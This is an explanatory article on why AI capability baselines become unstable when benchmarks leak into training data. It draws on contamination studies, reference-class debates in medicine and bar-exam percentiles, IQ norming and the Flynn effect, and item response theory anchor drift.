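# Stability of AI capability baselines when benchmarks are also used for training

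## What a capability baseline is and how benchmarks enter training

A capability baseline is a reference value for judging whether an AI model's test score is high, low, normal or improved. For example, a score of 74 per cent on a science test is impressive if guessing yields 25 per cent and specialists reach 65, but poor if last year's models reached 90. The test is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. When the same benchmark also influences how developers train those models, scores can rise without a matching rise in ability. Most baselines consist of scores too, so they can also rise.

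Machine learning developers have long divided their examples into a training set and a test set. They adjust a model on the training set in whatever way helps, and use the test set only for scoring. A good test score counts as evidence of ability because the model was not trained on the test examples. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a benchmark as little more than this split plus a competition.

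Developers train today's language models in two main stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In pretraining, the model learns patterns from an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet, to produce a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model, for example through fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning (rewarding good outputs). Public test questions appear on the same internet that pretraining draws on, and practice problems for post-training often resemble test problems. As Hardt points out, evaluators no longer know or control what a model was trained on before the test.

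### Common baselines

The lowest sensible baseline is the score expected from blind guessing, which is 25 per cent on a test with four options per question. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use a statistical model of benchmark results in which they assume that AI models score at chance until pretraining has used a certain amount of computing power, and improve from there.

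Claims that a model matches or outperforms experts need a human baseline that describes the people tested. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers report how many people took the test, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Where a human comparison is unsuitable, developers can use the scores of previously released models instead. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines need to be more rigorous and transparent for comparisons with AI to be meaningful.

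The natural baseline is an earlier model for a claim of progress and contemporary models for a claim of superiority. Much of the field relies on comparisons with contemporary models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best result so far on a relevant benchmark. Developers can also compare a model's scores before and after a change. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) ranks the model Soofi S against 15 other open models and tracks its scores from one saved version to the next. It also compares Soofi S closely with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same internal design, so any difference between the two should come from the training data.

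A baseline's reference class is the group of people or models whose results supply it. A norm is a statistical summary of their scores, such as a mean with its spread or a table of percentiles. Educational testers, following the psychologist Robert Glaser, call a score norm-referenced if it gives a position within such a group, and criterion-referenced if it gives performance against a fixed standard, whatever others achieve. A driving test is criterion-referenced, so every candidate can pass. An IQ score is norm-referenced, because the scale sets the median at 100 and half the population falls below it. A benchmark result can be read both ways. If a model scores 82 per cent, comparing that with the 80 per cent a job requires is a criterion-referenced reading, and saying it is 8 points above comparable models is a norm-referenced one. The norm-referenced reading doesn't show a general rise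 in scores, whether from ability or from familiarity with the test, because if every model gains ten points, no model's rank or distance from the mean changes.

### Routes of exposure

Exposure is any route by which a benchmark influences a model's training. The crudest route is copying, where the training data contains test questions word for word. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching web-scale text collections for exact wording, traces how this happens. Some benchmarks take their items from the web, as with the AIME 2024 competition problems. Quiz sites and later benchmarks reuse items from older benchmarks. Blogs and research papers quote items as examples. Sometimes a test question matches online text by coincidence. For most affected items, both the question and its correct answer appeared verbatim.

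Deleting exact copies of benchmark questions from training data leaves much related material in place. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions of the questions, synthetic data and text distilled from other models as examples. Reworded questions are also contamination, and they are harder to notice than copies.

Soofi S is a well-documented case of test questions entering training data. Droste and colleagues deliberately included paraphrased questions from the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks in a late phase of its pretraining. Their software identified those portions by the label "train". GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, has no training portion, but its whole test set is a single file that the hosting site labels "train" by default, so the software included it. Outsiders reading the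 published dataset found reworded GPQA questions in English and German, and the team withdrew its GPQA results.

Over that phase, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose from 32.3 to 43.4. The score did not jump suddenly, and the rise did not look unusual beside gains of 18.3 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 9.0 points on a set of science and engineering questions. It is unknown how much of the 11-point rise came from the leak.

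The 25 training portions that the team included on purpose entered by a different route, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task. The model practises the kind of task in the test without seeing the test items. Several developers have mixed instructions and answers into pretraining, or rewritten ordinary text to resemble question answering. The three researchers regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it can badly distort comparisons. Among 56 base models, those trained after November 2023 beat older ones trained with the same amount of computing power by about 7 points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K. The lead disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same task practice.

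Models can get plenty of such practice in post-training. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for AI agents that work through a computer's command line. The researchers checked all of them for overlap with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. Such a check can catch reused or paraphrased items, but training on other command-line tasks is still practice for a command-line test.

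In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) measured how much leaked benchmark questions can raise scores. They trained models in pairs on the same number of samples, one on general instructions only and the other with some benchmark questions mixed in. Exact copies of the tested questions, each repeated three times, raised a Mistral model's accuracy on MMLU from 45.1 to 89.2 per cent. Leaked questions that matched the tested ones only in meaning raised it just as much, from 43.4 to 87.5. A third version leaked other questions from the same benchmark, which Chai and colleagues call domain-level contamination. It is also a case of training on the test task, since the tested questions themselves stay out of training. This raised accuracy from 40.6 to 47.5 on MMLU, and from 26.9 to 86.1 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. These results show possible effects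 rather than typical ones, because they come from heavy, artificial contamination of one small model.

Benchmarks can also shape training when the training data contains no test-like questions. Developers train trial models on different mixtures of data, see which mixture scores best, and use it to train the full model, as Google did for Gemma and Meta did for Llama 3. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) argues that every data selection method has target tasks, usually unstated, and tests what happens when they are made explicit. Without using the test sets, the researchers scored 10 million web documents by their similarity to benchmark training examples, taught a simple classifier to predict the scores, and used it to filter the rest of the collection. Models trained on the filtered text performed as well as models trained on a strong standard dataset,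 with a little under half the computing power. *OPUS* (2026) applies the idea during training, using a small pool of documents that resemble a benchmark's validation questions (a part set aside for tuning) to choose which data the model learns from at each step.

Exposure can build real skill, so higher scores should not all be dismissed as inflation. When the document-filtering researchers selected training documents to target 39 other benchmarks, leaving out their own ten evaluation tests, the resulting models still scored at least as well on those ten as models trained on the standard dataset. Targeting the ten directly gave the best scores on them but somewhat weakened broader abilities. How far exposure raises a score beyond any real gain in skill is a separate question.

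Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, classify leaks by the safeguard each one defeats, and conclude that keeping a test set private blocks only the direct leak of its items. Their example is a confidential genomics test written from published case reports. The reports are on the web, so a model can recall the answers even if it was never trained on the questions. They also count as leaks any answers that a model finds during the test, for example by searching the web. This inflates scores too, but it results from the test conditions and doesn't involve training.

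### Splitting a score into ability and exposure gain

The points that exposure adds are the exposure gain, G. Let C stand for fresh-item ability: the score a model would get on newly written questions of the same kind and difficulty if it had had no exposure. An observed score S is then

S = C + G + noise

Noise is luck, both in which questions the test contains and in how the model happens to answer on the day. More questions and repeated runs shrink it, and do nothing to G. Leaving noise aside, the gap between a model (m) and its baseline (ref) is

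S_m − S_ref = (C_m − C_ref) + (G_m − G_ref)

Readers of a comparison want the difference in C. They get it only if the two exposure gains are equal and cancel.

A hypothetical model with C = 70 and G = 12 scores 82. Its reference group has C = 72 and G = 2, and averages 74. The model's score is therefore 8 points above the group's average, although its C is 2 points below the group's. The table shows three variations of this example.

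| Invented case | Model: C + G = score | Group: C + G = average | Apparent gap | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model more exposed | 70 + 12 = 82 | 72 + 2 = 74 | +8 | −2 |
| Group more exposed | 70 + 2 = 72 | 72 + 12 = 84 | −12 | −2 |
| Unexposed, abler model | 75 + 0 = 75 | 72 + 12 = 84 | −9 | +3 |
| Equal exposure gains | 70 + 12 = 82 | 72 + 12 = 84 | −2 | −2 |

The unexposed model is 3 points better than the group but appears 9 points worse. Anyone who trusts the norm will therefore look for a defect in that model, even though it is the only one whose score was not affected by exposure to the benchmark.

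The same practice material can raise some models' scores more than others'. In the experiments of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models gained far more from it than newer ones, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on a lot of it. The maximum score also limits gains, so a model with C = 95 can gain at most 5 points, however many test questions it has memorised.

The definition of C also excludes the benefit of practising the tested task, which is counted in G instead. A model that has practised a task does better even on new questions of that kind, so a freshly written test reveals memorised items but does not remove the benefit of practice. Someone who only wants that one task done could fairly treat practice as learning and count it in C, but this causes trouble when comparing models. Hardt compares the choice to one between two students, a weaker one who prepared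 well for the exam and a better one who prepared less. Anyone who wants the better student has to count preparation separately.

The identity also shows how much exposure gain each common baseline removes. Chance and fixed pass marks have no exposure gain, so all of G_m stays in the result. With a pass mark of 80, the model with C = 70 passes because of its exposure gain. Earlier models often had less exposure to a benchmark, so comparing against them overstates the improvement in later models. Contemporary models may have trained on much of the same web text, in which case part of the gain cancels. A model's own earlier version works well as a baseline if the change under study is unrelated to the benchmark, but for Soofi S the change was the data that contained the leak.

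Models that share a design can still differ in their exposure to test data. Soofi S beat Nemotron 3 Nano by 1.6 points on HumanEval and 2.7 on MBPP, both well-known programming benchmarks, but lost by 7.1 on LBPP, which Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware. Unequal exposure would produce that pattern, but so would a real difference in the skills the three tests require, and the scores can't separate the two explanations. Outsiders rarely have the information to estimate exposure. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it themselves because they have no access to the training data.

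### What stability means

A baseline is stable if a given score, or a given distance from the baseline, means the same thing over time. In the identity, a score keeps its meaning as long as G is constant, and a distance keeps its meaning as long as G_m − G_ref is constant. Both conditions can hold even when exposure is not zero.

Suppose the norm of 74 in the example dates from last year. This year's models are no more capable, with C still at 72, but their exposure gain has grown from 2 to 12, so they average 84. A typical new model therefore scores 10 points above the old norm. Recomputing the norm removes this false improvement, but it also changes how the unexposed model with C = 75 compares. That model was 1 point above the old norm and is now 9 points below the new one, although neither the model nor the test has changed.

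## Choosing the group a score is compared with

The unexposed model in the last example went from 1 point above average to 9 points below because the two averages came from different sets of models. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it can arise whenever people judge a single case by comparing it with a group, since every case belongs to many groups.

In the nineteenth century, the logician John Venn illustrated the problem of choosing a comparison group with invented statistics. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, belongs to both groups, and the two statistics lead to opposite advice about whether he should live there.

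Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who understood probability as long-run frequency, recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that would be Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira. If nobody has counted them, the rule doesn't help him choose between the two wider classes. Each added detail also leaves fewer members to count, until Smith is alone in his class. Alan Hájek argued in a 2007 paper, "The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too", that other major theories of probability face the same difficulty. He proposed treating conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion.

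Test percentiles also depend on the choice of reference class. A percentile is the share of a group that scores lower, so it can change when the group changes even if the score doesn't. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that people who make many predictions can use statistical tools to keep the problem small across the whole set, but that these tools can't solve it for any one individual. Someone asking whether one model's score is high faces the individual case.

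### Whether facts can settle the choice

Doctors face this problem whenever they call a test result normal, and philosophers of medicine have argued about it in detail. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to define health using facts alone. His reference class is "a natural class of organisms of uniform functional design", which in practice means people of one sex and one age group. A body part's normal function is what it typically contributes to survival and reproduction within that class. People are healthy if all their parts are ready to perform their normal functions with at least typical efficiency. A disease is an internal state that reduces some function below that level.

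Boorse divided the species by sex and age because bodies in those groups work differently. An infant's skeleton, for example, is still growing. He conceded that exactly how far below the average to set the cut-off is a convention, but held that the rest of the definition contains no value judgement.

Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, objected that the facts don't determine which class to use. If unusually heavy drinkers were treated as a class, damaged livers would be typical of it, and Boorse's definition would count those livers as healthy. He can't exclude the class by saying that the livers are diseased, because disease is what he is trying to define. He needs some other fact to justify using women as a class but not heavy drinkers.

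Kingma tried the criteria that Boorse's wording suggests for choosing a comparison group and found that none works. Being natural isn't enough, because diseases also occur in nature. Being common doesn't work either, because short-sightedness is very common, while queen bees are rare and surely deserve their own class. Nor does genetic resemblance distinguish men from people with Down's syndrome, since members of both groups resemble one another because of their genes.

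Kingma then imagined a rival theory that matches Boorse's except that it also sorts people by sexual orientation. Boorse's theory classifies homosexuality as a disease, although he denies that this makes it bad or in need of treatment. The rival theory classifies it as normal. Kingma argued that no fact decides between the two theories, so anyone who picks one is making a value judgement. She accepted that once somebody has chosen the reference class, the facts determine who is healthy.

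Boorse replied in 2014 with an analogy that Werkhoven reconstructs in *Health and Reference Classes* (2020). "Mare" could be defined as an adult female horse or an adult female mammal, but only the second definition includes an adult female pig. Usage shows that the first is correct without appeal to anyone's values, and Boorse thinks medical usage settles the meaning of "disease" in the same way. Werkhoven finds this unconvincing as it stands, since critics can answer that medical usage reflects what doctors value. He nevertheless defends Boorse's project, arguing that theorists may use familiar cases of disease to choose their reference classes, just as a philosopher of causation starts from familiar causes, and that the resulting definition can still be purely descriptive.

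Osteoporosis is an awkward case for Boorse if his account is judged by medical usage. Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, describes how doctors diagnose elderly women and men with it when their bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) below the mean for young women. Many of these patients are ordinary for their age, but their bones are more likely to break, and doctors want the diagnosis to reflect that risk. Boorse knew of the case and suggested that old age might not be a proper stage of human life, in which case young adults would be the right comparison class for the elderly. He also saw that this would make menopause a disease. Binney gives a simpler explanation that fits what the doctors wrote at the time, which is that they wanted to predict fractures and chose the class that let them do so.

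Hausman (2014), in *Health and Functional Efficiency*, defends Boorse by giving statistics a smaller role. In his example, Peter can walk for miles without pain, while George has to stop after a couple of blocks. We can tell that Peter's hip is healthier without knowing how common either condition is. Statistics then help decide what level counts as adequate, which is usually somewhere near the median. Teeth are one exception. Hausman thinks that teeth without decay set the standard for dental health even where few people have them, because people can readily attain it. He wasn't replying to Kingma's 2007 argument, and his formal definition of efficiency still mentions a reference class, so he narrows her problem but doesn't remove it.

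The same division applies to benchmarks. People can see that one model answered more questions correctly than another without a reference class, but they need one to call a score high or normal. Which class they should use depends on what they want to decide.

### Hiring tests and dementia claims

In 1981 the US federal government began using within-group norming, also called race-norming, for employment tests. Testers converted each applicant's raw score into a percentile among applicants of the same race or ethnic group. Employment services in 38 states adopted the practice. The same raw score could place a Black applicant at a middling percentile among all applicants and a much higher one among Black applicants.

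Both percentiles were arithmetically correct, but people disagreed about which one employers should act on. Supporters of the practice wanted to counteract racial bias in the tests, and critics said it favoured Black applicants. A government-commissioned study released in 1989 found that unadjusted scores were not strongly related to job performance, so the overall ranking was not clearly a better guide for employers. Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

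Norms of this kind later worked against Black Americans in the National Football League's concussion settlement. Retired players had to show cognitive decline to receive payment for dementia, and the assessment used separate norms by race. Some Black players failed to qualify with scores that would have counted as impaired under the norms for white players. The league announced in June 2021 that it would stop using race-based norms, and a court approved the change in March 2022. By August 2022, more than 300 Black former players had qualified for payments or treatment after their earlier claims failed. Comparing a score with those of a lower-scoring group makes it look better, which helps a job applicant but harms someone who has to prove an impairment.

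### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers, with a score around the top 10 per cent of test takers. The model scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which is half multiple-choice questions and half written work. The body that writes the exam publishes no official percentiles, and OpenAI did not document how it calculated the percentile it reported.

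Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that GPT-4's reported percentile matched a chart for the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February failed it in July, and repeat takers score well below first-time takers. Martínez recalculated the percentile against other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
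|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | about 68th | about 86th | about 48th |
| First-time takers | about 62nd | about 79th | about 42nd |
| Those who passed | about 45th to 48th | about 69th | about 15th |

The last row shows a range because Martínez gives 48th in his summary and 45th in his results. The figures for first-time takers and for those who passed are estimates. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve, took the first-timers' average from official data and inferred the spread from other published figures. To represent people who passed, he removed all scores below 270, the most common pass mark.

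In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez said that first-time takers seemed the most accurate comparison, but that if the percentile was meant to show how GPT-4 compares with actual lawyers, the right group was those who passed. The researchers who first calculated the percentile rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The February group is hard to defend for either purpose because it consists largely of people who had recently failed the exam.

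GPT-4's percentile fell furthest on the essays because its score of 140 was below the first-timers' average of 143.8. Its multiple-choice score of 158 offset the low essay score. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the graders had marked the essays, so the essay score is less certain.

GPT-4 ranked far above GPT-3.5 whichever group was used, but the choice of group also affected the size of the improvement. OpenAI placed GPT-3.5 at about the 10th percentile and GPT-4 at about the 90th, a rise of 80 points. Martínez estimated that they were at the 2nd and 62nd percentiles among first-time takers, a rise of 60 points.

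### The quality of human baselines

The bar exam at least had thousands of human scores to compare with. Most AI benchmarks have no existing human scores, so researchers recruit people, and the baseline then depends on whom they recruit and how they test them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that human baselines for machine learning benchmarks have often been noisy because of small samples, and recommends that researchers calculate in advance how many people they need. Suppose that experts' scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and a researcher tests six experts. Their average score then has a standard error of about 5 points, so a model that scores 4 points above that average may be no better than the average expert. The standard's reporting rules also cover anything about recruitment that is likely to bias the sample.

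Researchers disagree about whom to recruit because they are asking different questions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which suits its aim of comparing AI systems with the range of human abilities. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, takes its baseline from 24 people with research experience related to their tasks. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt is the baseline.

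When the baseline is the best expert attempt, it depends on how many experts tried the task. On average, the better of two randomly chosen experts is at about the 67th percentile of all such experts, and the best of five is at about the 83rd. A baseline drawn from more attempts is therefore harder to beat, even if the experts are no better. The comparison also depends on whether the model gets one attempt or several.

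Effort varies just as widely. *TasteVal* paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field before starting. The 424 online participants in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) answered an average of 18 questions in about 53 minutes, or about three minutes per question. They earned £15 an hour, came from a pool of people with experience evaluating AI, and had to pass attention checks. Three minutes may be enough for some questions, but a low human score on hard ones could be due to rushing as much as to a lack of ability.

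People and models should also work under the same conditions if the comparison is meant to show which is more able. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* calls for the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. *TasteVal* gave people the same computing and time budgets, and the same AI model to write their code, but barred them from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. Participants in the complementarity study could search the web and consult AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Their scores would therefore be a poor baseline for what people can do unaided.

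### Reference classes for models

A developer or buyer can reasonably compare a model with any of at least four classes of models. In the invented example below, the model has a fresh-item ability of 64 and an exposure gain of 10, so it scores 74.

| Comparison group | Ability + exposure gain = average | Apparent gap | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same release period | 68 + 14 = 82 | −8 | −4 |
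| Same training compute | 66 + 4 = 70 | +4 | −2 |
| Same developer's last model | 62 + 2 = 64 | +10 | +2 |
| Same degree of exposure | 65 + 10 = 75 | −1 | −1 |

The developer could truthfully announce a 10-point improvement, and a competitor could just as truthfully call the model 8 points worse than its peers.

Comparing a model with others released in the same period shows buyers whether they could do better with another current model. These models come from a similar stage of the field, and their developers had similar opportunities to train them on public benchmarks. But the group mixes small, cheap models with very large ones, and release dates are only a rough guide to benchmark exposure. Two models released in the same month may have training data that ends a year apart, with the benchmark published in between.

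**Same training compute.** Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computing power shows whether a developer gets more out of its compute than others do. Without this control, gains from using more compute can be mistaken for gains from a better method. Outsiders often have to estimate the compute, and a small model trained on a large model's answers benefits from the large model's compute, which its own total leaves out. Models with equal compute can also differ in how much they trained on material like the benchmark, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found when they compared older and newer models.

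Comparing a model with others from the same developer shows whether a change helped. The developer knows what it changed and can run both models with the same prompts and software. However, the group is tiny, and the comparison doesn't show how the model ranks against the rest of the field. New versions also tend to have new exposure to benchmark material, as with Soofi S.

Comparing models with the **same degree of exposure** to a benchmark is meant to show which is more able, apart from preparation. Of the four groups, this is the only one that directly aims to cancel out the gains from exposure. It is also the hardest to assemble, because developers disclose so little about exposure.

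### When exposure has to define the class

Exposure also matters when models are compared with people. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) argue that a high score from a model that has in effect seen the exam doesn't demonstrate what a person's first attempt would. They estimate that contamination adds about 5.4 points to accuracy on MMLU's science and technical questions. This is weak evidence because they didn't measure the gain but calculated it, multiplying accuracy by the share of questions they had found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4. Their argument about the comparison doesn't depend on this estimate.

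People also prepare for tests to different degrees. Law graduates practise on old bar exam questions, while *TasteVal*'s experts received only a high-level summary of their problem before starting. The people in a human baseline may therefore have had much less or much more exposure to the test than the model.

To compare ability, an evaluator needs a reference group whose scores gained as much from exposure to the benchmark as the model's score did. Grouping models by release period, compute or developer works only to the extent that these correlate with exposure. When they don't, the evaluator has to group the models by exposure directly.

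Kingma's example of heavy drinkers shows the danger of comparing a model only with others that trained on the same test questions. Inflated scores are normal in that group, just as damaged livers are normal among heavy drinkers. The comparison can still show which of those models is more able, but it can't show that their scores are sound. Hausman deals with a similar problem in medicine by judging health against environments in which the species can thrive. Otherwise, he points out, scurvy would count as healthy wherever nobody gets vitamin C. The equivalent for benchmarks is a baseline from models that haven't seen the test questions. It would reveal that a whole group's scores are inflated, but a model that had seen the questions would look more able than it is when measured against it.

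Even within a well-chosen group, the same exposure to a benchmark may raise some models' scores more than others. The evaluator also needs evidence of exposure that doesn't come from the scores being compared. If the evaluator classes a model as exposed because its score is suspiciously high, that score partly determines the group it is compared with, which is the circularity Kingma warned Boorse about.

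Reichenbach's trade-off is severe here. Droste and colleagues had 15 open models to compare with Soofi S. Restricting such a list to models with similar compute and exposure could easily leave one or two, too few for a useful average.

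## Computing a norm and keeping tests on one scale

Publishers of intelligence tests avoid this shortage by recruiting large groups. For the fourth edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, the publisher tested 2,200 Americans in 13 age groups of 100 or 200 people each, chosen to resemble the national population. Each test taker's score is relative to their age group.

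### From raw scores to a norm

The publisher first decides which population the norm should describe, then draws a sample from it and gives everyone the test under the same conditions. From the results it computes the mean M and the standard deviation s. A person with raw score x then gets a z-score, which is their distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − M) / s

The IQ scale is the same number in different units:

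IQ = 100 + 15z

Suppose the sample has a mean of 50 correct answers and a standard deviation of 10.

| Raw score | z-score | IQ scale | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −2 | 70 | 2nd |
| 40 | −1 | 85 | 16th |
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50th |
| 65 | +1.5 | 122.5 | 93rd |

The percentiles in the table assume that scores follow a bell curve. Raw scores often don't, so publishers commonly find the percentile first, by counting what share of the sample scored lower. They then assign the z-score that matches that percentile on a bell curve.

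A different sample would have produced a slightly different norm. The standard error of the mean is s/√n, where n is the number of people tested, so an age group of 200 fixes its mean to within about 1 IQ point. The norm is less certain far from the mean, because the spread is an estimate too. If scores follow a bell curve, the standard error at a given z is roughly

s × √(1/n + z²/2n)

With 200 people, that comes to 1.8 IQ points at a score of 70. This is separate from the luck in one person's performance on the day.

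### Why twenty models make a poor sample

An evaluator could apply the same formula to the scores of twenty language models. If they average 74 per cent with a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error comes out at 1.8 points. That figure is too small, because the formula assumes that each model was drawn independently, whereas a developer may tune several models from one base model or train a small model on a large one's answers.

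Suppose the twenty come from five developers, four from each, and that the scores of two models from the same developer have a correlation of 0.8. The effective sample size is then

20 / (1 + (4 − 1) × 0.8) = 5.9

The evaluator has about six models' worth of information, and the standard error is 3.3 points. A developer that releases four versions of one system can also distort percentiles, since each model accounts for 5 percentile points and the four together can move everyone else's rank by 20.

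It's also unclear what population the twenty represent, because developers decide which models to release and evaluators decide which to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, revised its main measure of progress in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been well behind the best models when they came out. This makes sense for tracking the leading models, but a percentile among those 14 would only show how a model ranks among leading models that were still available.

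Including more models would reduce chance variation in the average, but it would not remove a score gain that all the models share from exposure to the benchmark, so the result would be a more precise estimate of an inflated average.

### How norms age

Even a good sample describes its population only at the time of testing. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn collected 73 studies in which the same people had taken two IQ tests with norms from different years. People tended to score higher on the test with the older norms. Flynn calculated that average performance among Americans had risen by almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. Nobody had noticed because each new edition of a test reset the average to 100.

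Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect. In a 2014 meta-analysis of 285 studies, Trahan and colleagues estimated it at 2.3 points a decade, and nearer 3 for modern editions of the main tests. In 2015, Pietschnig and Voracek combined results from 31 countries and found a gain of 2.8 points a decade on whole tests. The gain was about 4 points on reasoning with unfamiliar material and about 2 on acquired knowledge, the opposite of what one would expect if people had simply learned more facts. In some countries, scores have since stopped rising or have fallen.

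Researchers disagree about the causes, with some favoring better nutrition and others less childhood disease, smaller families or more schooling. The evidence for schooling is unusually good because Norway lengthened compulsory education at different times in different places. Brinch and Galloway used this to estimate that an extra year of school raised young men's IQ scores by 3.7 points. Bratsberg and Rogeberg later found both the Norwegian rise and the decline that followed it among brothers in the same families, so changes in which families have children can't explain most of either trend.

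Some of the gain may come from familiarity with tests. People who have sat many timed tests know to guess and move on when they are stuck. Wicherts and colleagues analysed five sets of test data in 2004 and found that differences in underlying ability alone couldn't explain the pattern of differences between generations. Some parts of the tests had become easier by more than others, even for people of equal estimated ability. This doesn't show that the gains were meaningless, but a 3-point gain in score can't be read as a 3-point gain in intelligence. Flynn himself doubted that it could, and thought that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases.

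A publisher can renorm a test without settling any of this. It tests a new sample, recomputes M and s, and a score once again gives a person's place among their contemporaries. Until it does, old norms flatter people. At 3 points a decade, a score of 74 on norms that are 20 years old corresponds to about

74 − (3 × 2) = 68

on current ones. Many definitions of intellectual disability use a cut-off of about 70, so the age of the norms decides which side of the line this person is on.

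In the United States that can affect whether a defendant is executed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and defence lawyers have since asked courts to correct old scores for the Flynn effect. Some courts have accepted the correction and others have refused it. The diagnosis also requires serious difficulties in everyday life that began before adulthood, so the score isn't the only evidence. The correction is a population average, and no one can tell how far it holds for one defendant.

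Renorming also affects schools. Kanaya, Scullin and Ceci reported in 2003 that American pupils near the cut-off for intellectual disability lost an average of 5.6 IQ points when psychologists retested them on a newly normed edition. They were also more likely to receive that classification than similar pupils who took the old edition twice.

### Item response theory

Renorming restores a person's rank but discards the information about change, which anyone studying progress wants. To keep that information, test makers need a scale on which equal scores from different tests mean the same thing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes how psychologists developed item response theory to separate a test-taker's ability from the test's difficulty, and argues that AI evaluation needs a similar foundation.

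The simplest version, by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker one ability, θ, and each item one difficulty, b. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Ability and difficulty are measured in logits. When they are equal, P is 50 per cent. A test-taker whose ability is 1 logit above an item's difficulty answers it correctly 73 per cent of the time, and at 2 logits above, the figure is 88 per cent. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. The formula is called "one-parameter" because b is the only number that describes an item. Other versions add a slope, which measures how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers.

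Only the difference θ − b enters the formula. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary, and two separately analysed tests will generally have different ones. Linking puts the tests on one scale by using something they share. Flynn's studies used people who took both tests. Educational tests more often use anchor items, which appear in both tests. If the anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old test's scale and −0.3 on the new one's, the analyst adds 0.5 to every ability and difficulty on the new scale. This works as long as the anchors have not become easier or harder.

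### What exposed anchors do to the scale

Take a model with an ability of 0 and ten anchor items that each have a difficulty of 0. It has an even chance on each, so its expected score is 5. Now suppose that three of the anchors turned up in its training data, which makes them 2 logits easier for it. Its chance on those three is 88 per cent, and the expected score is

(7 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.881) = 6.14

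An analyst who still believes that all ten items have a difficulty of 0 will look for the ability that yields 61.4 per cent on such items:

ln(0.614 / 0.386) ≈ 0.47

The model appears almost half a logit more able than it is.

The error then spreads to the new items. Suppose a group of models like this one takes the new test, and the new items also have a true difficulty of 0. The models get half of them right. Under the formula, an item's difficulty equals the ability of models that answer it correctly half the time, so the analyst, who estimates these models' ability at 0.47, assigns the new items a difficulty of 0.47 too. Later an unexposed model of ability 0 takes only the new items, gets half of them right and receives an ability of 0.47. Its score is inflated because the scale has moved, even though the model has never seen an anchor.

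Psychometricians call such changes in difficulty item parameter drift. To check for it, they re-estimate each anchor's difficulty from the new results, put the old and new values on a common scale, and look for items that have moved by more than some limit, often around half a logit.

In the example, seven anchors have kept the same difficulty and the three exposed anchors have become 2 logits easier, so the anchors have become 0.6 logits easier on average. If an analyst aligns the averages, the seven unchanged anchors will appear 0.6 logits harder than before and the exposed ones 1.4 logits easier, which puts all ten over the limit. The usual remedy is to drop the anchor whose difficulty has changed most, align the rest and repeat. After three rounds, the exposed anchors are gone and the other seven show no change. Aligning on the median change instead gives the right answer without repeated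 rounds, because the median of seven zeros and three twos is zero.

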